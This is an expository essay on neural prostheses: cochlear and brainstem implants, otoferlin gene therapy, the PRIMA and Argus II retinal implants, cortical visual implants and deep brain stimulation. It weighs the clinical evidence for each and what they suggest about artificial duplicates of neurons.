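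Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring cross-modal plasticity in the auditory–visual cortex post cochlear implantation*, followed 20 children who had been deaf since before they learnt to speak. On a 0-to-9 scale of everyday listening, they averaged 0.9 before surgery, 2.3 a week after it, 3.1 at three months and 6.8 at a year. Hearing children averaged 8.1. Some of the children's progress was presumably ordinary development, but development would not explain the similar improvement in adults.

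A cochlear implant gives the auditory nerve a different and much poorer signal than it received before, and the brain learns to use it. An artificial duplicate of the hair cells would give the nerve the same signals as before, so an adult who once heard normally would not need to learn speech again.

### What the nerve and brain contribute

The learning can begin only if enough of the auditory nerve has survived. Esmaelpoor, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *Cross-modal functional plasticity after cochlear implantation* that hearing loss from inner-ear damage significantly reduces the number of nerve cells in the cochlea and strips insulation from those that remain.

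Post-mortem studies comparing different people have often failed to find that those with more surviving nerve cells had heard better with their implants. In 2014, Mohammad Seyyedi, Lucas Viana and Joseph Nadol instead compared the two ears of six people who had had an implant in each. The ear with more surviving nerve cells tended to be the one that had scored better on word tests. Because both ears fed the same brain, this result suggests that nerve survival does matter, and that differences between people's brains or histories of deafness had obscured its effect. However, six people is a very small sample.

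The brain's contribution is clearest in children born deaf. Anu Sharma, Michael Dorman and Anthony Spahr used scalp electrodes to measure how long the auditory cortex took to respond to a speech sound in 104 of these children (*A sensitive period for the development of the central auditory system in children with cochlear implants*, 2002). This delay shortens as hearing children grow up, so it indicates how mature the auditory pathway is. Children who received an implant by about age three and a half had delays normal for their age within six months of starting to use it. Those who received one after age seven had abnormal delays, and those in between varied widely.

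The device did the same job at every age, but the brain's readiness to use its signal differed. The ages are averages across many children, and the delay of one brain response does not measure language. But clinicians give similar ages for language. In the University of Cincinnati's *The gene therapy poised to rewrite childhood deafness* (2025), the ear surgeon Daniel Choo says the best time to acquire language is between birth and three, and that learning becomes significantly harder after seven.

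Adult brains also adapt. In 2007, Lina Reiss and colleagues reported on people with a short implant in one ear and some hearing left in the other, who could therefore compare an electrode's pitch with that of an ordinary tone. For some users, the pitch of the same electrode shifted by as much as two octaves over the first few years. Part of this was measurement noise, since results could differ by up to an octave between sessions. The rest was a slow, systematic change, and Reiss and colleagues thought the brain's adaptation to the implant was a likely cause. If so, what an electrode sounds like depends partly on what the listener has learnt.

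Researchers largely don't know why some people learn to use an implant faster than others, but an experiment on rats suggests that one factor is activity in the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem that releases noradrenaline across much of the brain and helps synapses change. In *Locus coeruleus activity improves cochlear implant performance* (2022), Erin Glennon and colleagues deafened rats, fitted them with implants and trained them to respond to particular sounds for a reward. The rats differed considerably in how fast they learnt and how accurate they became, although all had the same kind of device. Activity in the locus coeruleus predicted when a rat would begin responding to sounds and how accurate it would be in the long run.

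Glennon and colleagues then used light to activate the nucleus directly in some of the rats. These rats learnt faster and became more accurate. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed activity in the brain without changing the implant, and the rats' hearing improved. Nobody yet knows whether differences in this nucleus explain much of the variation among human users, who have to learn the sounds of a whole language rather than a few signals.

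### Can visual responses predict speech scores?

Researchers have also looked in the cortex for a predictor of speech scores. In deaf people, areas that normally process sound often respond more strongly to sights. Many have suspected that this visual takeover leaves less capacity for hearing with an implant, though others dispute whether these areas take on a new function at all. Five studies from 2024 and 2025 compared brain activity with speech scores, and their findings conflict.

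Two of them measured visual responses in or near auditory areas before surgery and got opposite results. Paul and colleagues showed silent videos of a man's mouth saying a word to 14 adults who were waiting for an implant. Those with larger responses in auditory areas when the video appeared understood speech in noise less well after a year with the implant. For *Cross-Modal Plasticity in Postlingual Hearing Loss Predicts Speech Perception Outcomes* (2024), Ávila-Cascajares, Waleczek and colleagues showed changing shapes to 18 adults in the week before surgery, with 35 hearing adults for comparison. Among the 15 patients whose speech scores they could analyse, those with larger responses over the right side of the head had better scores. After a year, patients with large responses recognised an average of 71 per cent of words, compared with 48 per cent for those with small responses.

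A moving mouth and a changing shape are different stimuli, and the two teams measured different parts of the brain's response, so both findings could be correct. But Ávila-Cascajares and colleagues did not predict which part of the response would matter. They tested several and found the strongest link with one, which makes a chance finding more likely.

Measurements after surgery also disagree. Paul and colleagues tested another 15 adults, who had used an implant for at least a year, and here larger responses to the start of the video went with better speech. In both of their groups, however, stronger brain rhythms of 8 to 12 cycles a second while the lips were moving went with worse speech. (Their 13 hearing participants served as controls.)

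Esmaelpoor and colleagues used light to measure blood oxygen in the brains of 23 adult implant users and 17 people with normal hearing. A month after their implants were switched on, some users' auditory and visual areas were more closely coupled during speech tasks, and these users tended to understand less speech at one year. An earlier study by Fullerton and colleagues, which used the same imaging technique but calculated the coupling differently, found that closer coupling went with better understanding of speech in noise.

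Weglage and colleagues found that, before surgery, their 17 patients had smaller responses in the visual cortex than 17 hearing people. The patients with larger, more normal responses later recognised more words. But Qiao and colleagues found that, in 20 deaf children, higher activity in both visual and auditory areas a year after surgery went with lower scores. Their statistics are hard to follow, because they report correlations between −0.43 and −0.51, each with a probability below 0.001 of arising by chance, when the probabilities for 20 children should be between about 0.02 and 0.06.

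None of the five studies analysed more than 29 implant users, and each could have chosen among many measures of brain activity. This evidence doesn't establish whether visual responses in a deaf person's auditory cortex predict better or worse results with an implant.

### When there is no nerve to stimulate

Some people cannot benefit from a cochlear implant because they have no working auditory nerve. In adults, a common cause is neurofibromatosis type 2, a genetic disease in which tumours grow on the nerves of both ears. Removing the tumours often destroys the nerves. An auditory brainstem implant uses a similar processor but has its electrodes on the cochlear nucleus, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the auditory nerve.

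Most of these patients become aware of everyday sounds and lip-read better with the device, but few can follow speech by listening alone. One difficulty is that cells tuned to different frequencies lie partly at different depths in the cochlear nucleus, so electrodes on its surface cannot reach them in order of frequency, as electrodes along the cochlea can. The current also excites different types of cell in the nucleus at once.

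The condition of the remaining tissue may matter as much as how much of the pathway is left. In 2009, Vittorio Colletti and colleagues compared adults who had received brainstem implants because of tumours with adults who had received them after losing the use of the nerve in other ways, such as through injury. On recognising speech without lip-reading, the tumour patients averaged 10 per cent and the others 59 per cent, although the electrodes were in the same place in both groups. A plausible explanation is that the tumours, or the surgery to remove them, had damaged the cochlear nucleus itself. The comparison cannot prove this, because the groups also differed in their illnesses and histories.

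### Repairing the ear instead

Since 2022, doctors have been able to compare the implant with a treatment that repairs the biological part. Some children are born deaf because they lack a working gene for otoferlin, a protein that hair cells need to release neurotransmitter. Their hair cells still convert vibration into an electrical signal but cannot pass it on to the nerve. In gene therapy, a surgeon injects the cochlea with a harmless virus that carries a working copy of the gene.

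The treatment often works well. *DB-OTO Gene Therapy for Inherited Deafness* (2025) reports a trial in 12 profoundly deaf children. After 24 weeks, nine had improved enough that they would generally not need an implant, and three of those had normal hearing sensitivity. With more participants and longer follow-up, 80 per cent reached the trial's target and 42 per cent achieved normal hearing, according to the University of Washington's *FDA Approves First and Only Gene Therapy for Genetic Hearing Loss*. The US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the treatment as Otarmeni in April 2026.

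The largest trial so far used a different version of the therapy. Mass General Brigham's *Hearing Restoration From Gene Therapy for Inherited Deafness Lasts Years* reports that the trial treated 42 people aged from 10 months to 32 years at eight sites in China and followed them for up to two and a half years. *Comorbid Auditory and Visual Dysfunction* reports that 38 of the 42 recovered some hearing. Two of the three adults recovered some hearing, but they gained less than the children.

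In a study published in 2025, Cheng and colleagues matched 11 young patients who had received gene therapy with 61 who had received implants. According to Scimex's *Gene therapy can outperform a cochlear implant for children with congenital deafness*, the groups did about equally well at three months, but the gene therapy group was ahead at six and 12 months on responses to sound, speech in noise and music.

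In the results reported by HMP Global Learning Network, gene therapy patients had a median score of 32 out of 40 after a year on a questionnaire about everyday listening, and implant patients had 28. Gene therapy patients could recognise words when the speech was one decibel quieter than the noise, while implant users needed it to be 5.3 decibels louder than the noise. Children with gene therapy in one ear and an implant in the other sang 67 per cent of notes in tune, compared with 37 per cent for children with two implants. Implants lose the most information when conveying pitch and when there is background noise, so one would expect restoring the natural signal to bring these advantages.

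Zeng and colleagues read the same study more cautiously, although one of them, Yilai Shu, leads the Chinese gene therapy trial. They describe the two groups as comparable after a year, with gene therapy marginally ahead on three of 46 tasks. Chance alone would produce about two differences of that size among 46 tests. The questionnaire result is statistically stronger, but it relies on reports from parents who knew which treatment their child had received. Gene therapy probably gives better hearing in noise and for music, but 11 patients are too few to say by how much.

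The therapy's repair may also be incomplete. Zeng and colleagues describe recordings from 15 treated ears. A response from the auditory nerve was detectable in only two, one from a middle stage of the brainstem in nine, and one from higher up in all 15. They suggest that the repaired synapses may carry the slow envelope of a sound but not its fine timing. If so, these children would share one of the limitations of implant users.

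One patient shows that restoring the signal is not enough by itself for understanding speech. Within 26 weeks, an 11-year-old treated in both ears became much better at locating sounds, with the average error falling from 93 degrees to 40. But the child still scored 2 per cent or less on every speech test, while two of the younger children in the trials recognised more than half of single-syllable words. The 11-year-old had missed the years in which hearing children learn to understand speech, and repairing the ears did not make up for that. This is a single case, though, and 26 weeks may have been too short.

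The otoferlin treatment can work only because the hair cells are still there. In *Restoration, Not Bypass*, Selvasingh and Shinn (2026) expect implants to remain indispensable for people whose sensory cells, synapses or nerves are beyond repair. They add that nobody yet knows how long the gene therapy's effects will last.

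## Retinal implants: how much depends on the surviving retina

A retinal implant substitutes for photoreceptors much as a cochlear implant substitutes for hair cells. Auditory nerve fibres carry the hair cells' output directly to the brainstem, but the photoreceptors' output passes through two further stages of neurons before it leaves the eye. PRIMA, which is placed under the retina, stimulates the earlier stage. An older device, Argus II, sat on top of the retina and stimulated the later stage, bypassing most of the eye's own processing.

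### What survives when the photoreceptors die

The photoreceptors form the layer furthest back in the eye. The bipolar cells lie in front of them, along with two kinds of cell that carry signals sideways. Horizontal cells connect neighbouring photoreceptors, and amacrine cells connect bipolar and ganglion cells. These connections let a ganglion cell compare the centre of its patch with the ring around it. The ganglion cells are nearest the front, and their axons run across the retina's inner surface to the optic nerve.

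Age-related macular degeneration damages the macula, the central area of the retina that people use for reading and recognising faces. In geographic atrophy, an advanced form that affects about five million people, the photoreceptors there die in patches. *Simultaneous perception of prosthetic and natural vision in AMD patients* notes that the inner retinal cells largely survive and that patients keep blurry peripheral vision.

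Retinitis pigmentosa is inherited and does more damage. According to *Retinal Plasticity*, mutations in more than 60 genes can cause it, and symptoms mostly appear in late adolescence. The rods and cones die across the retina, so eventually all the bipolar and horizontal cells lose their input. An implant can work only because many inner neurons survive, but they may have gone without normal signals for decades.

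### How PRIMA works

PRIMA is for people with geographic atrophy. The chip is two millimetres square, thinner than a hair, and has 378 pixels, each 100 micrometres wide. A surgeon slides it under the retina, where the photoreceptors have died. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when a patient looks at a page.

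A camera on a pair of glasses films the page, and a pocket processor adjusts the contrast, brightness and magnification. A projector in the glasses shines the processed image through the pupil onto the chip 30 times a second, in near-infrared light that the remaining photoreceptors cannot detect. Each pixel converts the light into a pulse of current, which lasts longer where the image is brighter. The current stimulates the bipolar cells next to the pixel, and the signal continues through the ganglion cells to the brain. The light also powers the chip, so it needs no wires.

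The chip does only part of a photoreceptor's job. Its pixels need much brighter light than an ordinary scene provides, as *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system* explains, so the camera has to capture the scene and the projector has to supply the light. Each pixel also covers an area that would hold hundreds of photoreceptors in a healthy macula. It conveys no colour, and its current can excite ON and OFF bipolar cells together. Still, because the signal enters near the start of the retina's circuitry, the living cells can do much of their usual processing. *Enhancing prosthetic vision by upgrade of a subretinal photovoltaic implant in situ* reports that this preserves many features of the retina's natural code, though the direct recordings supporting such claims come from rodents.

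### From pixel size to reading

Eye charts measure the angle spanned by the smallest detail a person can make out. Someone with 20/20 vision can see a gap of one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) in a letter C. At 20/400, the gap has to be 20 times wider. Researchers often use the base-10 logarithm of this angle in arcminutes, called logMAR. On that scale, 20/20 is 0, 20/200 is 1, and higher numbers mean worse sight.

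A gap must be about one pixel wide to show up on a grid of pixels. One millimetre of retina corresponds to 3.6 degrees of the visual field, according to *A model of ganglion axon pathways accounts for percepts* (Beyeler, Nanduri and colleagues, 2019), so a pixel 0.1 millimetres wide covers 0.36 degrees, or 21.6 arcminutes. A gap of that size corresponds to about 20/430 on an eye chart, or 1.33 logMAR (the logarithm of the gap's width in arcminutes).

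Holz and colleagues put the limit on acuity at 1.32, presumably because they used a slightly different figure for the size of the eye. When they tested users by sending letter Cs directly to the glasses, without the camera or zoom, the average acuity was also 1.32. The surviving retina and the brain were therefore passing on essentially all the detail the chip could supply. This suggests that smaller pixels would give PRIMA's users sharper sight, whereas cochlear implant users cannot benefit from all the electrodes they already have.

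Zoom has let users read print as small as 20/42, much smaller than the chip can resolve without it. Details in 20/42 print are 2.1 arcminutes wide. The system can enlarge print up to 12 times, and enlarging it ten times makes those details 21 arcminutes wide, about the width of a pixel.

The drawback is a narrow view. A chart letter is five times as tall as its smallest detail, so the smallest legible letter is about five pixels tall and wide. The chip is only about 20 pixels across, so it can show roughly four such letters at once, at any zoom level. That would make reading slow even for a skilled user. Frank Brodie, medical director for PRIMA at its maker, Science Corporation, says in BrightFocus' *PRIMA Implant Brings Vision Restoration Within Reach* that patients started to read again, but "not fast, not quickly".

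### The PRIMA trial

Holz and colleagues report on 38 people with an average age of 79. All had geographic atrophy in both eyes and visual acuity of 20/320 or worse in the eye that received the chip. The trial was open-label with a single group, so all participants received the chip and everyone involved knew it. The researchers compared each person's sight with their sight before surgery. Success meant a gain of at least 0.2 logMAR, or ten letters on a standard chart, after a year.

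Of the 38 participants, three died, one withdrew and two were unavailable for testing. Among the remaining 32, 26 (81 per cent) succeeded. Counting the six missing people as failures would lower this to 68 per cent. When participants could choose whether to use the glasses, the average gain was 25.5 letters and the largest was 59. At home, 27 of the 32 could read letters, numbers or words with the device. José-Alain Sahel, one of the trial's leaders, says in the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Retinal Implant Restores Central Vision in Patients with Age-Related Macular Degeneration* that some were reading pages of a book. Recognising faces remains a goal.

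Without zoom, the chip gave an acuity of about 1.3 logMAR, and Holz and colleagues say the participants' own peripheral vision was about as sharp. Most of the gain on the letter chart must therefore have come from magnification and other image processing, which healthy photoreceptors don't do. Ordinary magnifying aids typically improve acuity by 0.24 logMAR, about half the average gain with PRIMA. But the trial did not compare PRIMA with an electronic magnifier, so we cannot tell how much better it is than the best available alternative. A magnifier could not restore sight in the blind area at the centre, though, and 30 of the 32 participants did see something there with PRIMA.

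Holz told Scientific American that optimal use of the device takes months of intensive training. At six months, only 20 of 35 people had gained ten letters. Among other things, users have to learn to point their eyes so that the projected light lands on the chip. A questionnaire about the effect of poor vision on daily life showed no change, although Holz and colleagues say the trial was too small to detect one and the questions may not suit people who see so little.

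Nineteen people, half of the group, had a total of 26 serious adverse events. Raised pressure in the eye was the most common, with six cases. Five people had tears at the edge of the retina, three had a hole in the macula, and one had a detached retina. Most of the events occurred within two months of surgery, and nearly all of those cleared up within another two months. The surgery also apparently destroyed some living tissue. The area of dead retina grew by 8.5 square millimetres in the treated eyes, compared with 2.5 in the untreated ones, which Holz and colleagues attribute to the surgery. Natural acuity did not get worse on average.

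Science Corporation funded and designed the trial and analysed the data. An independent board reviewed the results. Nitish Mehta, a retina specialist who was not involved in the trial, told Retinal Physician that the benefits seemed to outweigh the risks for the right patient, but that he wanted more data.

PRIMA received a European CE mark in July 2026, which allows sales in 30 countries. Science Corp. said then that it expected the first commercial implant soon, in Germany. The device does not yet have approval in the United States. *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* (Stan, 2026) reported in November that the company was seeking US approval through a humanitarian exemption, a route for devices that treat small groups of patients.

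### Argus II and the streaks of light

Argus II was for people with retinitis pigmentosa. It also used a camera on a pair of glasses and a portable processor, but the processor sent its signal wirelessly to electronics on the outside of the eyeball. A cable ran from there through the wall of the eye to 60 electrodes tacked to the inner surface of the retina. The electrodes mainly stimulated the ganglion cells, so the processor would have had to extract contrast, motion and the other features that the retina normally extracts, and reproduce the signals that each type of ganglion cell would have sent. It could not do this with 60 electrodes that each excited many cells of different types.

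The designers of Argus II hoped that each electrode would produce one small phosphene, a spot of light caused by stimulation, and that the spots would combine like bulbs on a scoreboard. The best acuity recorded with the device is 1.8 logMAR, or about 20/1,260, so the smallest visible detail was three times as large as with PRIMA. Most users could not tell which way a set of stripes ran. Beyeler and colleagues say that some could distinguish letters, though it took them more than 40 seconds, so Brodie went too far in telling Retinal Physician that users could not distinguish letters of any size.

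Beyeler and colleagues stimulated single electrodes in three people with Argus II and one with its predecessor, and asked them to draw the phosphenes they saw. Few of the drawings showed a round spot. Most showed streaks, wedges or ovals, and one woman drew only thin lines. The drawings for a given electrode were fairly consistent, so careless drawing alone does not explain the shapes.

An electrode on the inner surface of the retina can make a person see a streak of light because it sits over axons from distant ganglion cells, which cross that surface on their way to the optic nerve. If the current triggers a spike partway along one of these axons, the brain receives the same signal as if the spike had begun in the cell itself. The person then sees light in the part of the visual field that the distant cell normally covers. When the current excites a whole bundle of axons, the person sees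 light all along the bundle's path.

Beyeler and colleagues tested this by estimating the paths of the axons in each person's eye, using a map based on photographs of 55 other eyes. In all four people, the streaks lined up with the axons under the electrodes better than chance. The map explained between 39 and 57 per cent of the variation in the streaks' direction for three people, but only 2 per cent for the woman who drew thin lines. PRIMA largely avoids the problem because it lies on the other side of the retina, away from these axons.

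### What users say they see

Electrodes that produce streaks could still be useful if people learnt to compensate for the distortion. Erickson-Davis and Korzybska (2021), in *What do blind people “see” with retinal prostheses?*, spent two years observing and interviewing 16 people in Paris and London who had received Argus II or a similar implant with 150 electrodes, the IRIS II. All had once had normal sight. They described flashing lights, fireworks and Christmas lights, and one compared the phosphenes to "exploding, pink popcorn". They said seeing with the implant was fundamentally different from the vision they remembered.

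The users could still work out what was in front of them. The image faded within seconds unless they kept moving their heads, and it covered at most 20 degrees of the scene, so they had to scan and assemble the pieces. One woman recognised a car by combining the different glints from its bumper, bonnet and windscreen. A man identified a tree by finding a vertical line, then tilting his head up and seeing many small flashes, which he took to be leaves. Users often relied on hearing and touch for information the image didn't provide.

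Users became better at this with training, but they and their therapists agreed the flashes never came to look more like ordinary sight, even after years. Using the device remained tiring, and many people stopped. One researcher said none of the 12 recipients he had worked with was still using it two years later. Some who continued used it for pleasure, for example to watch leaves shimmer.

Erickson-Davis and Korzybska suggest thinking of such implants as a new sense that substitutes for vision, rather than restored vision. That seems a fair description of Argus II, whose users recovered some information about their surroundings but not the signals that used to carry it. The device is therefore poor evidence for artificial duplicates. The description fits PRIMA less well, since Brodie says its users draw the letters they are shown in the right shape, with a slight yellow tint. But he works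 for the maker, and no comparable independent interviews with PRIMA users are available.

### How the retina rewires

PRIMA's better results may mean that an implant should leave as much processing as possible to living cells, but they could also come from its smaller pixels or from treating a different disease than Argus II does. A third implant, the Alpha IMS, helps to separate these explanations. It sat under the retina, as PRIMA does, and had 1,500 electrodes, but its users had retinitis pigmentosa. Beyeler and colleagues give its best acuity as 20/546, which is better than Argus II's. Yet Erickson-Davis and Korzybska cite a comparison that found no significant difference in clinical outcomes between the two, although the Alpha IMS should have been seven times sharper. A good position and many electrodes were apparently not enough, and one likely reason is the state of the tissue.

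After photoreceptors die, the remaining retina, which an implant relies on, also changes. *Bridging the gap of vision restoration* describes how bipolar cells first pull back the dendrites that used to receive signals, then grow new branches that can connect elsewhere. Some bipolar cells die. Müller cells, the retina's main support cells, swell and form scars. *Nanoparticle-based optical interfaces for retinal neuromodulation* adds that some amacrine cells form synapses with horizontal cells, connections that a healthy retina lacks. In the last phase, the circuitry reorganises throughout the retina and many neurons die.

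These changes interfere with an implant in different ways. A scar separates the electrodes from their targets, so the device needs more current, and the current spreads further. Where bipolar cells have died, a device under the retina has little to stimulate. If the surviving cells have new connections, even a perfect copy of the photoreceptors' old signals would produce the wrong output. Telias, Nawy and Kramer (2020) point out in *Degeneration-Dependent Retinal Remodeling* that the ganglion cells also become spontaneously overactive, which makes it harder for the brain to pick out the implant's signals from the background.

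In the PRIMA trial, people with geographic atrophy who could not see in the centre of their vision became able to read there. Telias and colleagues' conclusion that remodelling "precludes meaningful vision restoration in blind individuals" is therefore too pessimistic for this disease. But Brodie says that the company chose geographic atrophy first because the cells above the dead patches are undisturbed. "Undisturbed" is probably too strong, since *Bridging the gap of vision restoration* reports broadly similar structural changes in both diseases, and the trial's eye scans, which showed an intact inner retina, are too coarse to reveal individual synapses. The inner retina in geographic atrophy seems to be in good enough condition to pass on what 378 pixels can supply, but whether it could handle a much finer signal is unknown.

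Pfeiffer and Jones (2022), in *Current perspective on retinal remodeling*, argue that every treatment meant to restore sight must account for these changes, and suggest combining such treatments with molecules that diffuse through the retina. Timing also matters for the gradual replacement argument. In Chalmers's scenario, a chip takes over from a working neuron at once, so the neighbouring cells never lose their input and nothing causes them to rewire. Retinal implants are installed years after that input is lost, so some of their shortcomings result from the delay and are not evidence against the possibility of an artificial duplicate.

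### Implants in the visual cortex

People whose ganglion cells or optic nerves have died cannot use a retinal implant. For them, researchers are testing devices that stimulate the visual cortex. To reproduce ordinary sight, such a device would have to calculate how each cell there would have responded to the scene after all the earlier processing, and then activate it accordingly. Nobody can do this yet. Like auditory brainstem implants, cortical implants stimulate the pathway at a later stage, where the neural code is harder to imitate.

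The implants can produce phosphenes. These are mostly round, according to *Playing the electric light orchestra*, though some people have reported elongated ones or vivid colours that seemed to come from another world. Electrodes that penetrate the cortex need 10 to 100 times less current than electrodes on its surface.

In a study from the CORTIVIS project, surgeons implanted 96 penetrating electrodes in a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* reports that 88 of them produced phosphenes, and that she could distinguish between phosphenes produced by electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart. After training, she recognised some letters, including I, L and O, and could locate objects every time. The surgeons removed the implant after six months, as planned, without complications. Blind users of Orion, which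 has 60 electrodes on the surface of the cortex, could locate fist-sized targets and detect a moving bar, according to He and colleagues.

The newest human results are modest. In October 2026, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced that a third person had received the intracortical visual prosthesis, a set of small wireless stimulators that the Illinois Institute of Technology developed over almost 30 years. Laws (2026) writes in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that the prosthesis's developers compare the vision it provides to looking through the holes of a colander. The implant does not let people read, recognise faces or do without a cane. Elon Musk's company Neuralink has a cortical implant called Blindsight, but no human results. Delgado (2026) reported on 4 December in *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon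 Musk* that Musk had announced the first implantation was near.

These devices bypass more of the visual system than any retinal implant, and people with them still see light. So a person can have a visual experience without any current activity in the eye or optic nerve. A biological naturalist can easily accept this, because the cortex that responds to the stimulation is living tissue. The poor image quality is also weak evidence against artificial duplicates, because the electrodes supply input to cortical neurons rather than replacing them, and only a few people have tried the devices.

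### When the manufacturer stops supporting an implant

Second Sight, the American company that made Argus II, stopped producing it in 2019 to concentrate on Orion. The next year the company nearly ran out of money and laid off most of its staff. By then more than 350 people had received its retinal implants. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that users could no longer count on repairs, spare parts or the software improvements they had expected. When Jeroen Perk's external processor broke in late 2020, the company could not help him, and he had to find a replacement through other patients and doctors.

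The implants themselves were fairly durable. *Effects of the Argus II Retinal Prosthesis System* reports that only two of 30 had failed after five years, although 12 of the 30 people had suffered serious complications. But a working implant is useless without the glasses and processor. One of Erickson-Davis and Korzybska's interviewees compared losing a working implant to going blind a second time.

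A photoreceptor renews its own parts and needs only what the body supplies. An artificial substitute that depends on a company for maintenance can work as well as the cell for years and then stop for reasons unrelated to the patient or the device. PRIMA's users already faced this risk when its first maker, the French company Pixium Vision, went into liquidation. Medical Device Network reports that a Paris court had to approve the sale of the device to Science Corporation.

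## Deep brain stimulation: changing a circuit without replacing it

Unlike a cochlear or retinal implant, a standard deep brain stimulator delivers the same pulse all day, whatever is happening around the person. It can still stop a tremor within seconds, and surgeons have implanted at least 300,000 such devices, according to Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*. Because the device relieves symptoms caused by the death of neurons, it might seem to do the dead neurons' job.

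### The device and its targets

A surgeon passes a thin lead into the target region. Metal contacts near its tip deliver current, and a wire under the skin connects them to a battery-powered pulse generator, usually below the collarbone. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) dates US approval to 1997 for essential tremor, 2002 for Parkinson's disease and 2003 for dystonia, in which involuntary muscle contractions twist the body into abnormal postures.

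The usual targets for Parkinson's disease are the subthalamic nucleus and the internal part of the globus pallidus. Both belong to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement. Surgeons often target the globus pallidus for dystonia too, and for essential tremor they usually target a part of the thalamus that relays signals from the cerebellum.

In obsessive-compulsive disorder, surgeons place the electrodes in a bundle of fibres called the anterior limb of the internal capsule, or in the neighbouring ventral striatum and nucleus accumbens. The FDA allows this under a humanitarian exemption. Stimulation for depression is still experimental. Researchers have tried stimulating the nucleus accumbens, the medial forebrain bundle and the subcallosal cingulate, and some of their studies found no benefit.

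Deep brain stimulation typically delivers 130 to 180 pulses a second, each lasting 30 to 200 microseconds, at 0.5 to 5 milliamps (Neumann and Darmani, 2026, *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*).

### One pulse for every neuron in range

Suppose a patient's stimulator delivers 130 pulses a second to the subthalamic nucleus, each 1.2 milliamps in amplitude and 60 microseconds long. That is one pulse every 7.7 milliseconds, or about 11 million a day. The amplitude and pulse width largely determine how far from the contact the current can trigger spikes, and the frequency determines how often it does so.

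In *Analysis of patient-specific stimulation with segmented leads in the subthalamic nucleus*, patients needed a median of 1.2 milliamps when the current spread evenly around the lead. The study's model estimated that this current activated about 8 cubic millimetres of tissue, out to a distance of 1.6 millimetres. Such estimates are rough. Another model, cited in *Using Directional Deep Brain Stimulation to Co-activate the Subthalamic Nucleus*, gives a reach of about 2.5 millimetres for 1.4 milliamps. In the first study, side effects appeared at a median of 2.7 milliamps, when the activated volume was 22 cubic millimetres. Some of the nearby tissue is involved in emotion and motivation, which is one reason stimulation can affect mood and self-control.

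A deep brain stimulator delivers the same pulse to every neuron in the activated volume, whether or not that neuron was about to fire. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of deep brain stimulation across spatiotemporal resolutions* (Neumann, Steiner and Milosevic, 2023) describes a model in which each pulse activates the ends of all the incoming axons at once, so its effect depends on the mix of excitatory and inhibitory axons in the tissue. In the thalamic target, most are excitatory, so a pulse makes the neurons fire. In the globus pallidus, most are inhibitory, so the same pulse briefly silences the neurons. The subthalamic nucleus has a more even mix, and a pulse inhibits its neurons weakly.

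### How stimulation relieves symptoms

In Parkinson's disease, the neurons that supply the basal ganglia with dopamine die. The basal ganglia then inhibit the thalamus and motor cortex too strongly, and movement becomes slow and stiff. The subthalamic nucleus seems to be overactive, so researchers first supposed that stimulation shut it down. Surgeons could already relieve the same symptoms by destroying part of the nucleus or of the globus pallidus. In three patients, injecting drugs that silenced the nucleus also rapidly relieved symptoms, much as stimulation did later.

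But a stimulated region keeps sending signals. When researchers briefly stimulated the subthalamic nucleus in monkeys with drug-induced parkinsonism, neurons in the globus pallidus fired more. Since the nucleus excites these neurons, they should have fired less if it had shut down. This is likely because a pulse can trigger spikes in a neuron's axon even while its cell body is quiet. The finding led to the idea of an "information lesion", in which neurons keep sending spikes, but in a pattern set by the stimulator instead of their own.

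Another explanation is that stimulation helps by sending spikes backwards along axons to the motor cortex. In 2009, Viviana Gradinaru and colleagues used light to control selected cells in parkinsonian mice. Activating the axons that run from the cortex to the subthalamic nucleus relieved the symptoms, but directly inhibiting the nucleus did not. Later experiments on rodents found that inhibiting the nucleus could help. In monkeys, the backward activation was unstable over time and occurred only when researchers stimulated the subthalamic nucleus. Stimulating the globus pallidus also relieves Parkinson's symptoms, so backward activation is unlikely to be essential.

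A third account is that stimulation works by suppressing beta, a rhythm of 13 to 35 cycles a second that is exaggerated in the subthalamic nucleus in Parkinson's disease. Neumann and Darmani report that beta is stronger in people with worse symptoms and that effective stimulation weakens it in proportion to the benefit. However, Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, note that beta accounts for only about 17 to 20 per cent of the variation in severity between patients and has little to do with tremor. Tremor is among the symptoms that stimulation relieves best, so suppressing beta can't be the whole explanation.

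Neumann and colleagues treat these accounts as complementary, which seems right, because driving axons at a new rate could itself disrupt an abnormal rhythm. They also point out that some synapses weaken faster than others under rapid stimulation. In the subthalamic nucleus, excitatory synapses from the cortex weaken quickly while inhibitory ones keep some of their strength, so the neurons stay suppressed. In the substantia nigra pars reticulata, another part of the basal ganglia, the inhibitory synapses weaken quickly and the neurons start firing again within seconds.

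### What the timing suggests

Symptoms respond to stimulation at different speeds. In Parkinson's disease, tremor and rigidity usually improve within seconds or minutes, slowness over hours, and problems with posture and walking over days or weeks, according to *Targeting neuroplasticity in patients with neurodegenerative diseases using brain stimulation techniques*. In dystonia, jerky movements respond quickly, but fixed postures take weeks or months to improve. *Evidence of Neuroplastic Changes after Transcranial Magnetic, Electric, and Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that in most studies the benefit levelled off after about three months.

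Improvement that builds up over three months, often without any change in settings, must involve more than the immediate effect of each pulse. Plasticity is the obvious explanation. In dystonia, the cortex has too little inhibition, and *Habituation After Deep Brain Stimulation in Tremor Syndromes* notes that inhibition takes months of stimulation to return to normal, about as long as the symptoms take to improve. The change also lasts for a while after someone turns the device off.

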